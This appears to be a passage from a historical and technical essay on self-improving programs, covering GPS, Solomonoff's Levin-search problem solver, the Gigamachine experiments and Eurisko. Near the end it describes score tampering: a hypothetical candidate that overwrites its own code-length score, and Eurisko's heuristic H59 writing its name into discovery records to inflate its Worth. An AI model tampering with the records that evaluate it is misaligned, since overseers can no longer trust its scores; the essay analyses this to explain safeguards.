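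The table saves GPS a lot of searching. The logic problems have twelve operators, so a blind search for a three-step solution has 12 × 12 × 12 = 1,728 sequences to try, even without counting the different parts of an expression that each operator might change. If the table narrows every choice to three operators, only 27 sequences remain. As Minsky pointed out, the method's success depends on how specific the table is.

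GPS can also prove trigonometric identities, once someone supplies the objects, operators and differences for trigonometry. Newell, Shaw and Simon wanted GPS to take over more of that preparation. They thought it would be easy to write a program that lets GPS fill in the logic table itself by comparing the two sides of each rule. For example, the rule that turns "A or B" into "B or A" belongs under "change position" because the letters change places. They called this "one narrow piece of learning". It would let GPS link differences to operators, but a person would still have to decide which differences GPS should look for.

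### The set of differences as a problem for GPS

Newell and Simon (1959) addressed that remaining choice in *A Variety of Intelligent Learning in a General Problem Solver*. In Minsky's description, GPS was to be "self-applied" to the problem of discovering sets of differences appropriate for a given subject. Minsky did not spell out the details, but GPS accepts only problems that consist of objects, operators and a goal, and this restriction largely determines them.

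The objects would be sets of differences. Each difference is in practice a small test that checks two expressions for a certain kind of mismatch. The operators would alter a set, for example by adding a test, dropping one, or splitting one into two. The goal would be a set that lets GPS solve problems in a field such as logic without much wasted search.

The logic example suggests two ways a set of tests can be bad. If the set contains only the test for position, GPS puts S on the correct side of "and" but cannot detect that "implies" should be "or", so it gets stuck. If the set contains a single test that reports any mismatch, GPS detects every mismatch, but the table has to list all twelve operators under that one difference, so it doesn't help GPS choose among them. A good set detects every mismatch that matters and links each one to only a few operators.

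To improve a set of differences, GPS would have to compare it with other sets. It would need a list of the ways one set can differ from another, such as "misses some mismatches" or "links a test to too many operators", and a table that links these defects to repairs. The repair for the second defect, for example, might be to split the test. Somebody has to supply this list and its table. GPS could be set to look for a better list of defects, but that search would need yet another list. This is a concrete case of the regress of improvers, and it ends wherever a programmer writes a list by hand.

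The rest of GPS would stay fixed: the three types of goal, the methods for pursuing them, and the procedure that evaluates a goal and picks a method. The standard for a good set would also stay fixed. GPS could check with little computation whether a set links each test to only a few operators, but a set that passes this check might still not help. A more reliable test is to have GPS try a batch of logic problems with each candidate set, but every step of the search would then take a lot of computation.

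GPS already worked routinely on a second problem for the sake of a first, using a planning method described in Computers and Automation. It strips a logic problem of detail, ignoring the connectives and the order of the letters, and then uses all its usual machinery to solve the simpler problem. The solution serves as a plan for the original. In the published example, the first plan cannot be carried out, but the second works. A plan helps with only one problem, whereas GPS would keep a new set of differences and use it from then on.

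Minsky used the term "bootstrapping" for applying a problem-solving system to improving some of its own methods. He considered the idea old and familiar, but thought Newell, Shaw and Simon's was "perhaps the first specific proposal" for carrying it out. A comparison with Solomonoff's report supports him. Solomonoff had explained why his machine was suited to improving itself, but not which rule it should improve first or how it would recognize a better one. Newell, Shaw and Simon specified one part of their program to improve and a format in which the program could work on it.

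Minsky described the self-application as future work and reported no results from it. In a later account from the publisher Taylor & Francis, the major criticism of GPS is that it could not learn from problems it had already solved. This indirect evidence suggests that the proposal did little to change the program people came to know.

Even a successful run might not have led to recursive self-improvement. A better set of differences for logic would make GPS better at logic but not at finding sets of differences, because that search relies on the separate list of defects. GPS would have to improve that list too before one improvement could speed up the next. Solomonoff's machine had a modest loop of this kind, even in its simple version. The layout that solved the tenth problem gave the machine a starting point for the twelfth, and the new layout could in turn be a starting point for others.

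## Solomonoff's problem solver of 1985, step by step

The system that Solomonoff described in 1985 uses the same search procedure to solve the problems people give it and to improve the probability distribution that guides it, because both tasks have the same form. The General Problem Solver, by contrast, would have needed a separate list of defects and repairs to improve its own set of differences.

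### Two kinds of problem

An *inversion problem* consists of a program M and a string c, and the system has to find a string x such that M(x) = c. Running M forwards, from x to c, is easy, but the system has to work backwards. For the equation x + sin x = 3, M computes x + sin x, c is 3, and the answer is about 2.18. To integrate x·e^(x²), the system uses an M that differentiates expressions and looks for an expression whose derivative is x·e^(x²). One answer is e^(x²)/2. Finding a proof is also an inversion problem. M takes a theorem and a proposed proof and outputs "Yes" if the proof is valid, so the system looks for a proof that makes M output "Yes" for the given theorem.

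A *time-limited optimization problem* consists of a time limit and a program M that scores every string. The system must find the highest-scoring string it can before the time runs out. One of Solomonoff's examples is to design, within six months, a car that meets certain specifications at the lowest cost. Another is to find the best physical laws for a body of data. The time limit makes the second example well defined, since nobody can establish that a theory is the best possible, only that it is the best found so far.

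In an inversion problem, the system looks for x itself, while in an optimization problem it looks for a program that reads M, the time limit and the results of earlier trials, and outputs the next string to try. Solomonoff thought that almost every problem in science and mathematics fits one of these two forms, at least approximately.

### Which candidate to try first

Solomonoff introduced his search with a gambling house that offers many bets, all with the same prize. Bet *i* costs *d*ᵢ dollars and wins with probability *p*ᵢ. The outcomes are independent, and a gambler can make each bet only once. To spend as little as possible on average before winning, the gambler should always choose the remaining bet with the highest ratio *p*ᵢ/*d*ᵢ.

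Comparing two neighboring bets, A and B, shows why. If A comes first, the gambler pays for A, and pays for B only if A loses. The expected cost is

*d*_A + (1 − *p*_A)·*d*_B.

In the other order it is

*d*_B + (1 − *p*_B)·*d*_A.

The first sum is smaller if *p*_A·*d*_B is greater than *p*_B·*d*_A, or equivalently, if *p*_A/*d*_A is greater than *p*_B/*d*_B. So swapping two adjacent bets saves money whenever the one with the lower ratio comes first.

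A search should find a solution in as little time as possible. Suppose candidate A has a 50% chance of being a solution and takes ten minutes to test, while B has a 20% chance and takes one minute. Testing A first takes 10 + 0.5×1 = 10.5 minutes on average, and testing B first takes 1 + 0.8×10 = 9 minutes. B should come first, even though it is less likely to be a solution, because it is much quicker to test.

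The system rarely has the testing times in advance. The distribution lists candidates with their probabilities, but the system must run a candidate to find out how long it takes, and some candidate programs never stop.

### Levin search

Solomonoff got around this with a method that he adapted from the Soviet mathematician Leonid Levin, who had published a two-page note on search problems, Levin (1973), *Universal Sequential Search Problems*. The procedure, now called Levin search, goes as follows:

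1. Choose a small time limit T.
2. Run each candidate for at most *p*T, where *p* is its probability.
3. Stop if a candidate turns out to be a solution.
4. Otherwise double T and go back to step 2.

A candidate that takes time *t* finishes in the first round in which T exceeds *t*/*p*, because its share of the round, *p*T, must exceed *t*. As T grows, the search therefore finishes candidates roughly in order of increasing *t*/*p*, as the betting rule requires, even though the times are not known in advance. In the example, *t*/*p* is 5 minutes for B and 20 minutes for A. If T starts at one minute, B finishes in the round with T = 8, when its share is 1.6 minutes. A would not finish until the round with T = 32. A program that never stops uses only its share of each round.

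If a solution has probability *p* and takes time *t* to generate and test, the search can take almost 4*t*/*p* to find it, because it doubles its time limit after each failed round. Solomonoff gives an upper bound of 2*t*/*p*, which a short calculation shows is too low.

- The probabilities add up to at most one, so a round with limit T takes at most T in total.
- If T is the limit in the last round, the earlier rounds had limits of T/2, T/4 and so on. All the rounds together take less than 2T.
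- The round before the last did not reach the solution, so its limit, T/2, was at most *t*/*p*. Hence T is at most 2*t*/*p*, and the total is less than 4*t*/*p*.

The result is 2*t*/*p* only if the last limit is barely above *t*/*p*. For example, if a solution has probability 1/1000 and takes one second, *t*/*p* is 1,000 seconds. If the limits start at one second, the limit of 1,024 seconds is enough, and the rounds add up to at most 2,047 seconds, about twice *t*/*p*. If the solution takes 1.03 seconds instead, *t*/*p* is 1,030 seconds. The limit of 1,024 seconds is then slightly too short, so the search needs another round with a limit of 2,048 seconds, and the total can reach almost 4,095 seconds, nearly four times *t*/*p*.

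The mistake seems to go back to Solomonoff (1979), *LevinSearch79*, the private notes in which he first worked out the design. He calculated there that a single round with a limit near *t*/*p* takes about *t*/*p*, and that repeatedly doubling the limit would multiply this by at most two. The factor of two accounts for the earlier rounds but not for a last limit that is larger than necessary. His last paper gives the same bound for the same procedure. The 1985 paper does mention a factor of four, but for a system that changes its distribution during a search.

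Multiplying the limit by a different fixed number doesn't help. If each limit is *r* times the one before, the worst case is *r*²/(*r* − 1) times *t*/*p*, which is 4 when *r* is 2 and 4.5 when *r* is either 1.5 or 3. But a machine can do better by running all the candidates side by side, giving each a share *p* of the processor. The solution then gets its *t* seconds by the time the whole search has taken *t*/*p*. Solomonoff mentioned this version and noted that it needs far more memory, presumably because the machine has to store the state of every unfinished candidate.

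The difference between a factor of two and a factor of four matters little in practice, because *p* can easily be a billion times too small. In *A Few Notes on Multiple Theories and Conceptual Jump Size*, Grace Solomonoff quotes her husband recalling that he used *t*/*p* as a rough estimate of search time before he met Levin, though he had no proof that any search could achieve it. He called *t*/*p* the *conceptual jump size* of a problem. She adds that people have made little use of Levin search on real problems.

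Levin had shown that such a search takes at most a constant number of times as long as the best possible method, but the constant could be enormous. Under a stronger assumption, Solomonoff claimed that the search takes at most twice as long as the fastest method. He assumed that the distribution holds all the information available for solving the problem, and that the system can learn the testing times only by experiment. (If his claim rests on the earlier bound, as it appears to, "twice" should be "four times".) He warned that a superficial reader might think he was claiming to have solved most of artificial intelligence, but somebody or something still has to get all that information into the distribution.

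### Knowledge as probabilities

Solomonoff compared filling the distribution to building an expert system, in which programmers turn a specialist's knowledge into rules. One of his examples of how to do it is a planner that resembles the table in the puzzle program. For each problem, the planner assigns a probability to each of four methods: splitting it into subproblems, transforming it into an equivalent problem, solving it as an algebraic equation, and integrating it symbolically. The first two methods return their results to the planner, which then chooses again.

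These choices can continue forever, but long chains get little search time. Suppose the planner always gives transformation a probability of 0.3 and integration 0.2. Transforming a problem once and then integrating has a probability of 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. Transforming it twice before integrating has a probability of 0.018, so the search gives that plan less than a third as much time. The probabilities can also depend on the problem, so the planner can, for example, give integration a high probability when the problem contains an integral sign.

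Analogy is a less obvious example. Three pictures each show a figure followed by the same figure upside down. A fourth picture follows the pattern, and a fifth shows its figure twice the same way up. One operation, "print the figure, then print it inverted", is enough to describe the first four pictures together. Describing the fifth with the first three takes a second operation, so the description is longer. Solomonoff made up code lengths to illustrate the difference. The shortest codes for the group with the fourth picture had 100, 103, 103 and 105 bits, and those for the group with the fifth had 105, 107 and 108. A code of *n* bits contributes 2⁻ⁿ to the probability, so with these lengths the fourth picture is about thirty times as likely as the fifth to belong with the first three. In this way, a vague notion like similarity can become a number that the search can use.

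If the system fails to find a solution that its operator already knows, the operator can calculate *t* and *p* for that solution and see what went wrong. Using a faster computer or dividing the search among several machines reduces *t*. The operator can increase *p* by giving short codes to commonly used sequences of operations, as the system itself does when it updates.

### Updating by compression

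Let D be the data behind the current distribution, and let L₀ be the length of its code. When the system solves a problem, the problem and its solution together form a new item, PS, which takes L_PS bits to code separately. Updating means finding a code for D and PS together that is shorter than L₀ + L_PS.

A joint code can be shorter only if it uses something that the new item shares with the old data. Suppose several old solutions contain the same sequence of ten operations, and the new one does too. With seven equally likely symbols, each occurrence of the sequence has a probability of about one in 282 million and takes 28 bits. A better code defines a new symbol to replace the sequence. If the new symbol has a probability of 1/8, each use takes three bits. The definition also takes bits, so the new symbol shortens the total code only if the sequence occurs often enough.

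The new symbol also speeds up the next search. If the probabilities of its other symbols stay about the same, a later solution that needs those ten operations is now roughly 35 million times as probable, and its *t*/*p* falls by the same factor.

Solomonoff pointed out that compression is itself a time-limited optimization problem, like designing a car. The program M scores each candidate code by its length, and the time limit is about as long as the system took to solve the original problem. The same search, guided by the same distribution, can look for a better code.

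With this time limit, the system spends about half its time solving problems and half learning from them, so it has very little time to learn from a problem it solves quickly. If it finds no shorter description in that time, it can code the new item separately and lose only the time it spent. The limit also causes difficulty as the system gets older, because D keeps growing while the time for compression depends only on the latest problem. In his last paper, Solomonoff accepted that compressing a hundred problems together would give the best result but could take very long. As a shortcut, he proposed adjusting the system's language after each problem so that the language summarizes what the system has learned so far.

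He also wanted compression because the regularities that the system finds early on become material for later compression. Kepler's laws, for example, compressed Tycho Brahe's observations of the planets, and Newton discovered his own laws much more easily from Kepler's than he would have from the raw observations.

The human operator updates the distribution only until it contains enough information about compression for the search to make progress in the available time. The operator can shorten this period by adding useful information directly.

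### What updating does to a search

Solomonoff's arithmetic example shows how much there is to gain. The program that solves "35, 41, +: 76" is "first item, second item, add". It starts with a probability of 1/343, so *t*/*p* is 343*t*, or about a third of a second if one test takes a millisecond.

If updating on many such lines has made the first two symbols practically certain, only the choice among the four operators remains. The program then has a probability of about 1/4, so *t*/*p* falls by a factor of about 86, to 4*t*, or four milliseconds. Even if doubling makes the search take almost four times *t*/*p*, it now finishes in less than 16*t*, compared with 1,372*t* before.

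The improvement is gradual. The simplest updating rule in his last paper, Laplace's rule, makes a symbol's probability proportional to one plus the number of times it has occurred. The table applies this rule separately to each of the three positions, assuming that the four operators have occurred equally often.

| State of the distribution | Probability of the program | *t*/*p* |
|---|---|---|
| Seven equally likely symbols | 0.003 | 343*t* |
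| After 20 lines | 0.13 | 7.4*t* |
| After 100 lines | 0.22 | 4.6*t* |
| Only the operator still open | 0.25 | 4*t* |
| Operator predicted from the sign in the line | close to 1 | about *t* |

The last row needs a different kind of regularity. Solomonoff noted that the program's final symbol correlates with the third item of the line, so a plus sign nearly always means "add". Counting symbols by position won't reveal this, however many lines the system is given.

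A cruder updating rule would do much worse. If the system applied Laplace's rule to all the symbols together, ignoring position, "first item" and "second item" would each approach a probability of 1/3, and each operator 1/12. The program's probability would never rise above about 1/108, so *t*/*p* would stay at about 108*t* or more. The form of the distribution therefore limits how much the system can learn by adjusting counts, however many examples it gets. To get past that limit, it has to search for a new form of distribution, which is why it matters that compression can be one of the system's own problems.

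### TM1 and TM2

The notes of 1979 show how Solomonoff arrived at this. He was planning a "thinking machine", or TM, and divided the work between TM1, which solves problems, and TM2, which improves TM1.

In the first version of the plan, TM1 receives only induction problems. Each is a string of symbols, such as a series of measurements, and TM1 has to find an algorithm that gives the string a short code. Linear regression is one such algorithm, because after fitting a line to the data, the machine needs to record only the line and the small errors. TM1 tries algorithms in order of probability divided by computing time, under a limit that keeps doubling. Elsewhere in the notes, Solomonoff also discussed the two kinds of problem in the 1985 paper, those whose answers are right or wrong and "gray" ones whose answers get a score.

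TM2 searches for regularities in the algorithms that produced the best codes for all the earlier problems. Any regularity it finds can raise the probability of those algorithms, or of the concepts they use. A list of good codes is also a string of symbols, and TM1's job is to find regularities in strings, so Solomonoff saw that TM1 could do TM2's work if he treated the list as "just another" problem for TM1. His one reservation was that the list would probably differ in length from TM1's other problems. He wanted the problems and time limits to be similar, so that what the machine learned from one would be comparable with what it learned from another.

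TM1 could not do this from the beginning. "Initially, I will be TM2," Solomonoff wrote, meaning that he would design and improve the search algorithms himself. Later, TM1 itself would be TM2. In the 1985 paper, a human operator temporarily does the same job.

This arrangement stops the regress of improvers at TM2, which needs no TM3 because any improvement in TM1 also improves TM1's work as TM2. A person starts the process, as Turing's programmer did by writing the child program.

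Solomonoff worried that he would bias the search while he played the role of TM2. An algorithm that can examine a whole problem before choosing what to try can also steer the search, so he considered avoiding observations of the particular problem. He expected the difficulty to disappear once the machine took over, because its goal would be good predictions and bias would work against that. This was too optimistic, since the two-method puzzle program's only goal was to save time, and it still kept the slower order because of the evidence it had collected.

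Solomonoff is enthusiastic about the plan in his notes, but he also lists eight major problems. He had no initial set of concepts and no sequence of problems that would lead the machine to discover something like linear regression. He was unsure how the time limit should change with the length of a problem. He also noticed that a concept's probability depends on the time limit used to calculate it, since only algorithms that finish in time count, and he had only a rough idea of how to use that probability under a different limit.

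Each new solution also had to be close to earlier ones. He wanted the new part of a solution to take about 10 bits to describe, or perhaps up to 20. If each test takes a millisecond, *t*/*p* is about one second for 10 bits, 17 minutes for 20, and 12 days for 30.

### From 1985 to 2010

By 1985 Solomonoff had programmed very little of this. The only program he had written specifically for the system compressed text by assigning probabilities to symbols and defining new symbols for short sequences in the text. He had also worked out on paper how to add probabilities to an existing program by Patrick Winston, which learned to recognize structures from examples. He said the most important task ahead was to write programs that would demonstrate the system's problem solving.

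By 1989, Solomonoff's main research had moved to designing training sequences, according to the abstract of *A System for Incremental Learning Based on Algorithmic Probability* in *Abstracts of Selected Publications of Ray Solomonoff*. These sequences start with a machine that has only a few concepts and give it problems of increasing difficulty. The order matters because solving earlier problems can raise the probability of the right concepts, which lowers *t*/*p* for later problems and may make a problem that was hopeless for the new machine easy.

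In the abstract for his 2003 Kolmogorov Lecture, the first given at Royal Holloway in London, Solomonoff proposed letting the system change much more of itself. The system starts with a small set of problem-solving techniques and a distribution for estimating which technique will be best for a given problem. After each problem, the update can modify, add or delete techniques and change the distribution. Levin search is only the initial technique, whereas in 1985 it was a permanent part of the system.

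In the abstract that Royal Holloway published, Solomonoff reported that he had turned updating into an ordinary induction problem, which people could give to the system like any other. He thought the entire system could effectively replace itself with a more efficient one. Levin search covers all programs, so a better system is among its candidates, but finding it could take far too long. If the better system takes 60 bits to describe and one second to test, *t*/*p* is more than 36 billion years. If earlier updates have shortened its description to 20 bits, *t*/*p* is about 12 days. The proposal therefore depends on the training sequence and the quality of the updates, and the abstract reports no experiment with either.

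He put off this step in his later plans. In a talk at Dartmouth in July 2006, on the fiftieth anniversary of the original workshop, he described a "Baby Machine" that would begin with simple problems and a good learning algorithm. He planned to use existing machine learning methods for the first updates, and to have the machine work on updating its own distribution only after suitable training.

His last paper, published in 2010, divides the project into two phases. In Phase 1, each problem is a set of inputs with their correct outputs, and the system has to find a function that turns each input into its output. It builds candidate functions in a programming language such as Lisp by making a series of choices. If a choice has *k* options, each starts with a probability of 1/*k*. Levin search finds a function that works, and a standard compressor called prediction by partial matching, or PPM,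 then goes through the functions found so far. PPM predicts each symbol from the symbols just before it, and its predictions become the probabilities for the next search.

Solomonoff preferred to keep several solutions to each problem. A solution slightly longer than another may contain a part that turns out to be useful later. With two solutions for each of ten problems, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to choose one per problem. The system would compress each combination and keep the shortest 30 or so.

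In Phase 1, people choose the method for updating the distribution. The system doesn't work on improving the distribution itself until Phase 2, which adds time-limited optimization. The 1985 paper included both kinds of problem from the start, so the later plan is more cautious. Solomonoff wrote that his methods for training, updating and measuring learning were adequate for designing a true general intelligence. But he also wrote that the distribution needs to recognize useful subfunctions and the contexts in which they apply, which PPM does only to some extent. He added that the necessary changes seemed difficult to make fast enough.

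### Gigamachine

The computer scientist Eray Özkural built part of Phase 1. The program, described in Özkural (2017), *Gigamachine*, runs on a desktop computer and searches for programs in Scheme, a dialect of Lisp. It generates them from a grammar in which every rule has a probability, and the probability of a whole program is the product of the probabilities of the rules used to generate it. It uses Levin's search method, doubling the time limit each round.

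Özkural designed four ways to update the grammar and implemented two. One raises the probabilities of rules that appear in earlier solutions. The other adds each solution to the grammar as a procedure that later programs can call. The remaining two would have found general patterns in the solutions, such as a typical way of writing a loop, and fragments that several solutions share. He also tried a general-purpose compressor from a family related to PPM, and found that most of the programs it predicted were not valid Scheme. This counts against updating the grammar with an ordinary text compressor, at least without the modifications Solomonoff thought PPM needed.

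The test problems were very simple, and the machine received only a few examples of each. It needed 25,806 trials to find a function that squares a number. It later found one for the fourth power in 25,056 trials, by defining the square and applying it twice. It needed 8,413,333 trials to find the program `(not (if y x y))` for the logical function "not both". The next problem, "neither", took 427,582 trials, about a twentieth as many. A program of the same shape, `(not (if y y x))`, solves it, so the difference probably comes from updating rather than from an easier problem.

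The machine also generated fewer faulty programs as it learned, although nothing in its updating rules concerned errors. In one round of the search for the square, 97% of the candidates produced errors. In the same round of the last problem, 88% did.

The machine got stuck on the factorial function, which multiplies the whole numbers from 1 up to a given number. It found a program that fitted the first four examples, but after more than a day it had not found one that also fitted the fifth, and Özkural stopped it. He concluded that both the search and the updating needed major improvements.

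These results support part of Solomonoff's design by showing that solving one problem can greatly reduce the computation needed for the next, even with simple updating rules. But Özkural wrote those rules himself and the machine could not change them, so he was still filling the role of TM2. He thought the program had "little chance of rewriting itself" without further development, and left Phase 2 for later.

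## Does it help that the machine is not told? The argument and the case of Eurisko

Özkural's program never reached the stage at which a machine works on its own guiding probability distribution. That is the stage where the logical difficulty was supposed to arise, and Solomonoff had replied in 1985 that nobody needs to tell the machine what it is doing. His reply amounts to a short argument:

1. The difficulty arises only if the machine represents the object of its work as itself.
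2. This machine can neither obtain nor use the information that it is working on itself.
3. The difficulty therefore does not arise.

The conclusion is correct for the system he described. But most versions of the difficulty do not depend on what information the machine has, and his system avoids them mainly because of how it is built.

### What the machine could find out

Nothing in an updating problem indicates that the winning code will guide later searches. The machine may have learned something about such problems, for example that defining a new symbol for a repeated sequence often helps, but that is information about compression and would apply equally well to somebody else's records.

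The claim that the machine cannot obtain the information is slightly too strong, however. The record it compresses consists of problems and the solutions its own search found. If the search measures time by counting steps, it is deterministic, so the same problem and the same distribution always lead to the same solution. As long as the human operator doesn't intervene, a program that carries out the searches and updates could reconstruct all the solutions from the problems and the starting distribution. For a long record, that program takes fewer bits than the solutions do. A compressor with unlimited time could find the program, and would then have a working description of the machine that produced the record.

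In practice the machine doesn't have time to do this. To check such a code, it would have about as long as its latest problem took, and in that time it would have to repeat every search it had ever made. Even with unlimited time, it could use the program only to shorten the code, and nothing would identify the program as the machine's own. So it is safer to claim that the machine can't use the information than that it can't obtain it.

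### Difficulties that do not depend on self-knowledge

The premise about the difficulty itself is weaker. The containment argument is about whether a complete description fits in a finite memory, which doesn't depend on whether the machine can tell whose description it is. The argument about rules and the regress of improvers are about how a machine is built. All three arguments fail, but for other reasons. The two-method puzzle program kept the slower order even though it had no information about itself.

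Self-prediction is different. If a machine has to predict which candidate it will test next, but also follows a rule to test any candidate except the one it predicted, no prediction can be correct. The problem arises only if the machine applies the prediction to itself and lets it affect what it does. Solomonoff's system does neither during an update, since it can measure the length of a code without predicting its own next step.

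His answer works against this version of the worry, but it requires more than is necessary, because a machine can have information about itself and use it harmlessly. By Kleene's theorem, for example, some program can obtain its own text and count the symbols in it.

### A label on the string

A thought experiment can separate the effect of the machine's ignorance from the effect of its structure. Two copies of Solomonoff's system have the same problems, distribution and time limits, but in one copy, every updating problem labels the string to be improved as a description of the machine's own guiding distribution.

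We can first put the label in a memory cell that neither the search nor the scoring program reads. The two copies then test the same candidates in the same order and end up with the same code. The machine now contains the information, and no contradiction has appeared.

If the label is instead part of the problem's text, it can make a difference, because in Solomonoff's design the probabilities of the candidates can depend on that text. After a number of updates, the distribution may favor defining new symbols whenever the label appears, which would speed up updating. But the letter Q would have worked just as well if it had appeared on the same problems, because the machine uses the label only to sort problems and doesn't use its meaning.

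Finally, the machine could act on the label if its candidates could write anywhere in memory, including the cell that holds their own score. A candidate could then set its code length to zero and beat every genuine code. The label would do little to cause this serious failure. A candidate that writes the zero without reading the label is simpler than one that reads it first, so the search would probably reach it sooner. An unlabeled machine with the same access would fail in the same way.

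The original system's structure protects it. No candidate can change the search or the code-length criterion, and the machine finishes each search before it adopts a distribution for the next.

Not telling the machine that the code will guide its searches also has a drawback. Suppose two codes have the same length, but one would make the next problem much quicker to solve. A machine that only counts bits would rate them equally. If it could use the information about the code's role, it might compare them by search time.

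### What a shorter code leaves open

A change that shortens the total code can even lengthen the search, because the criterion counts every bit equally while each extra bit in a solution's code doubles the time needed to find it. Suppose the record holds 90 easy solutions with codes of 10 bits and 10 hard ones with codes of 20 bits, and each takes a millisecond to test. The codes total 1,100 bits. Using *t*/*p* as the estimate, finding every solution again would take about three hours, nearly all of it spent on the hard problems.

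Suppose an update removes one bit from each easy solution and adds three bits to each hard one. The total falls to 1,040 bits, so the machine accepts the update if stating it takes fewer than 60 bits. Finding every solution again would then take more than 23 hours.

The code that contains the machine's own search program is an extreme case. It would shorten a long record enormously, but using it as a guide to the next problem would only mean running the old search, which takes as long as before.

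In these examples the machine gets slower even on problems it has already solved. New problems may also differ from the old ones. Lenat, Hayes-Roth and Klahr (1979) pointed out that a self-modifying program can check whether a new rule would have helped in the past, but its only reason to expect the rule to help in future is evidence that its environment does not change too quickly.

A bad update can also slow the search for its own repair. Suppose the repair involves defining three new symbols, and the update has cut the probability of each definition from 1/8 to 1/64. The probability of the repair falls by a factor of 8 × 8 × 8 = 512, so a *t*/*p* of one minute becomes about eight and a half hours.

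Solomonoff's time limit gives some protection here, because it depends on how long the last problem took. If the bad update slows ordinary problem solving by the same factor, the updating session lengthens to match. But an update that damages only the methods for compression does not lengthen the session. The damage then goes unrepaired until an unusually hard problem comes up or the operator intervenes.

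None of this contradicts Solomonoff's claim that there was no logical difficulty, since a system can be free of contradictions and still get worse at its job or do harm. His paper does not discuss safety. As a safety measure, not telling a machine that the description it is improving is its own is hardly an option for present agents that are told to edit their own code. Even where it is an option, the thought experiment suggests that keeping the score out of the machine's reach matters far more than keeping the machine uninformed.

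### Eurisko: rules that change rules

Lenat and colleagues wanted programs to have explicit access to the parts they modify, and advised making any such part as "separable, clean, and explicit as possible". Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, had begun work on such a program in 1976. In *EURISKO*, Lenat (1983) described how the program looked for new concepts in a field and new heuristics, the rules of thumb that guided its own search.

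Eurisko grew out of AM, the Automated Mathematician, which Lenat wrote for his doctorate. AM started with 115 concepts from set theory and 243 heuristics, one of which was to find a more general version of any concept with few examples. By modifying and combining its concepts, it arrived at numbers, multiplication and primes. The journalist Johnson (1984) reports in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* that after about 200 discoveries, the share of good concepts fell from 62.5% to less than 10%. By then, AM was working on numbers with heuristics that Lenat had written for sets.

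Lenat's solution was to let the program discover heuristics the way it discovered concepts. Lenat and Brown recalled in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984) that this had seemed straightforward, but it proved much harder. AM defined each concept by a short Lisp program and made new concepts by changing these programs. Its definition of a set of sets, for instance, checked that something was a set and that all its elements were sets. Replacing "set" with "list" gave lists of lists, another sensible concept. But the conditions and actions of a heuristic could each run to more than a page of Lisp, and small changes to so much code nearly always produced something useless.

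Lenat therefore divided each heuristic into many small pieces, reducing the average piece from 60 lines to three. Eurisko stores these pieces in *units*, which are named lists of *slots*. Each slot holds one kind of information, so a change to it is more likely to make sense.

Concepts are units as well. The unit for the energy gun, a weapon in a war game, has slots called Worth and MyWorth. Worth measures how useful the gun is on a ship, and MyWorth measures how useful the unit has been to Eurisko. Both started at 500 on a scale that goes up to 1,000. Worth fell to 100 because thick armor made ships immune to the gun, while MyWorth fell to 400 because Eurisko's attempts to find analogies with other weapons produced nothing useful.

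Slots whose names begin with "My" describe the unit as part of a computer program. MyCreator holds the name of the person or heuristic that created the unit, and MyIsA marks it as a Eurisko unit. Each unit therefore carries something like the label in the thought experiment, and Eurisko has rules that can read the label and act on it.

Lenat did not separate rules from rules about rules. In one case, a heuristic called H12 had often succeeded, and another heuristic recommended generalizing anything with such a record. H12's quick test for whether it might be relevant consisted of several conditions joined by "and". Eurisko made a copy with "or" instead. The copy passed its quick test much more often but was no more useful, so Eurisko deleted it.

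Eurisko then wrote several heuristics that would have prevented the mistake. One banned replacing "and" with "or" in the conditions of a heuristic, another banned generalizing the quick test, and another banned any change to the main connective in a slot. Since most of these heuristics were probably too sweeping, Eurisko followed each only some of the time and recorded how well it worked. The ban on replacing "and" with "or" survived, as did a variant of the ban on generalizing the quick test. This is recursive self-improvement on a small scale, because the surviving heuristics affect how Eurisko makes later ones.

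Lenat had also stored the program's control code as units so that Eurisko could improve it. He reported that this "always resulted in bugs".

### Two tournaments

Eurisko's best-known success was in Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron, a war game in which each player spends a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of spaceships. A fleet can include up to 100 ships, each with about 50 parameters. Lenat entered 146 concepts by hand and supplied a starting fleet of twenty large ships, similar to those most players used. Eurisko changed the fleet, simulated battles between different versions, and turned the differences between winners and losers into design rules that guided further changes.

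The final fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armored, with many small weapons. Opponents with about twenty large ships sank more ships in each exchange of fire than they lost, but they ran out of ships first. The fleet won the national tournament in 1981. Some of its advantages came from loopholes in the rules. A hit on the crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 on board. The first hit left 100, which was enough.

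The organizers changed the rules, and Eurisko won again in 1982 with a different fleet. The second win is the best evidence that it had learned something reusable. Most of its earlier designs had become illegal or useless, but one general heuristic, to choose a value that is nearly but not quite extreme, still helped. According to Johnson, the organizers released the final rules only about a week before the tournament. Lenat said this would not have been enough time in the first year.

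It is harder to establish how much of the success was due to Eurisko's heuristics. Lenat checked the results every morning, deleted heuristics he considered wrong and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit and Eurisko 40%. Johnson puts the number of simulated battles at about 10,000, and Lenat puts the computing time at 1,300 hours, which works out to about eight minutes per battle. A much simpler program that simulated that many battles and kept the winners might also have found a strong fleet. Lenat's paper includes no such comparison for Traveller. It does include one for a simulation of biological evolution, where random mutation made almost no progress and mutation guided by heuristics made rapid progress, but it gives no figures.

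The results in mathematics were more modest. In about 500 hours, Eurisko considered a thousand new concepts and found 200 interesting ones, including 11 valuable heuristics. None was a powerful new heuristic for set theory or number theory. Eurisko also edited some of its own Lisp code, replacing one equality test with a faster and stricter one. Most such replacements introduced bugs, but a few were improvements.

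### The heuristic that took credit

One of the first heuristics that Eurisko created, H59, soon reached a Worth of 999, almost the maximum. At first Lenat could not see what was good about it. After monitoring it, he found that whenever Eurisko made a conjecture of high worth, H59 added its name to the list of discoverers. In Johnson's slightly different account, H59 looked for the new concepts with the highest Worth and put its name in their MyCreator slots. In both accounts, it gained credit for discoveries it had contributed nothing to.

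H59 needed little information about itself. It contained its own name and an instruction to write that name in certain records. Like the candidate that sets its code length to zero, it succeeded because it had access to the records that determined its score. No part of the program had to aim at this result. Eurisko favored rules with high scores and happened to create one that raised its own. The judgement was severely circular because the heuristic was writing the evidence used to evaluate it.

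Adding a rule against such entries would not have been enough, because the heuristics had full access to Eurisko's code and could have changed that rule too. Lenat finally set up a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the system could not modify. In this respect Eurisko became more like Solomonoff's design, in which no candidate can alter the acceptance test.

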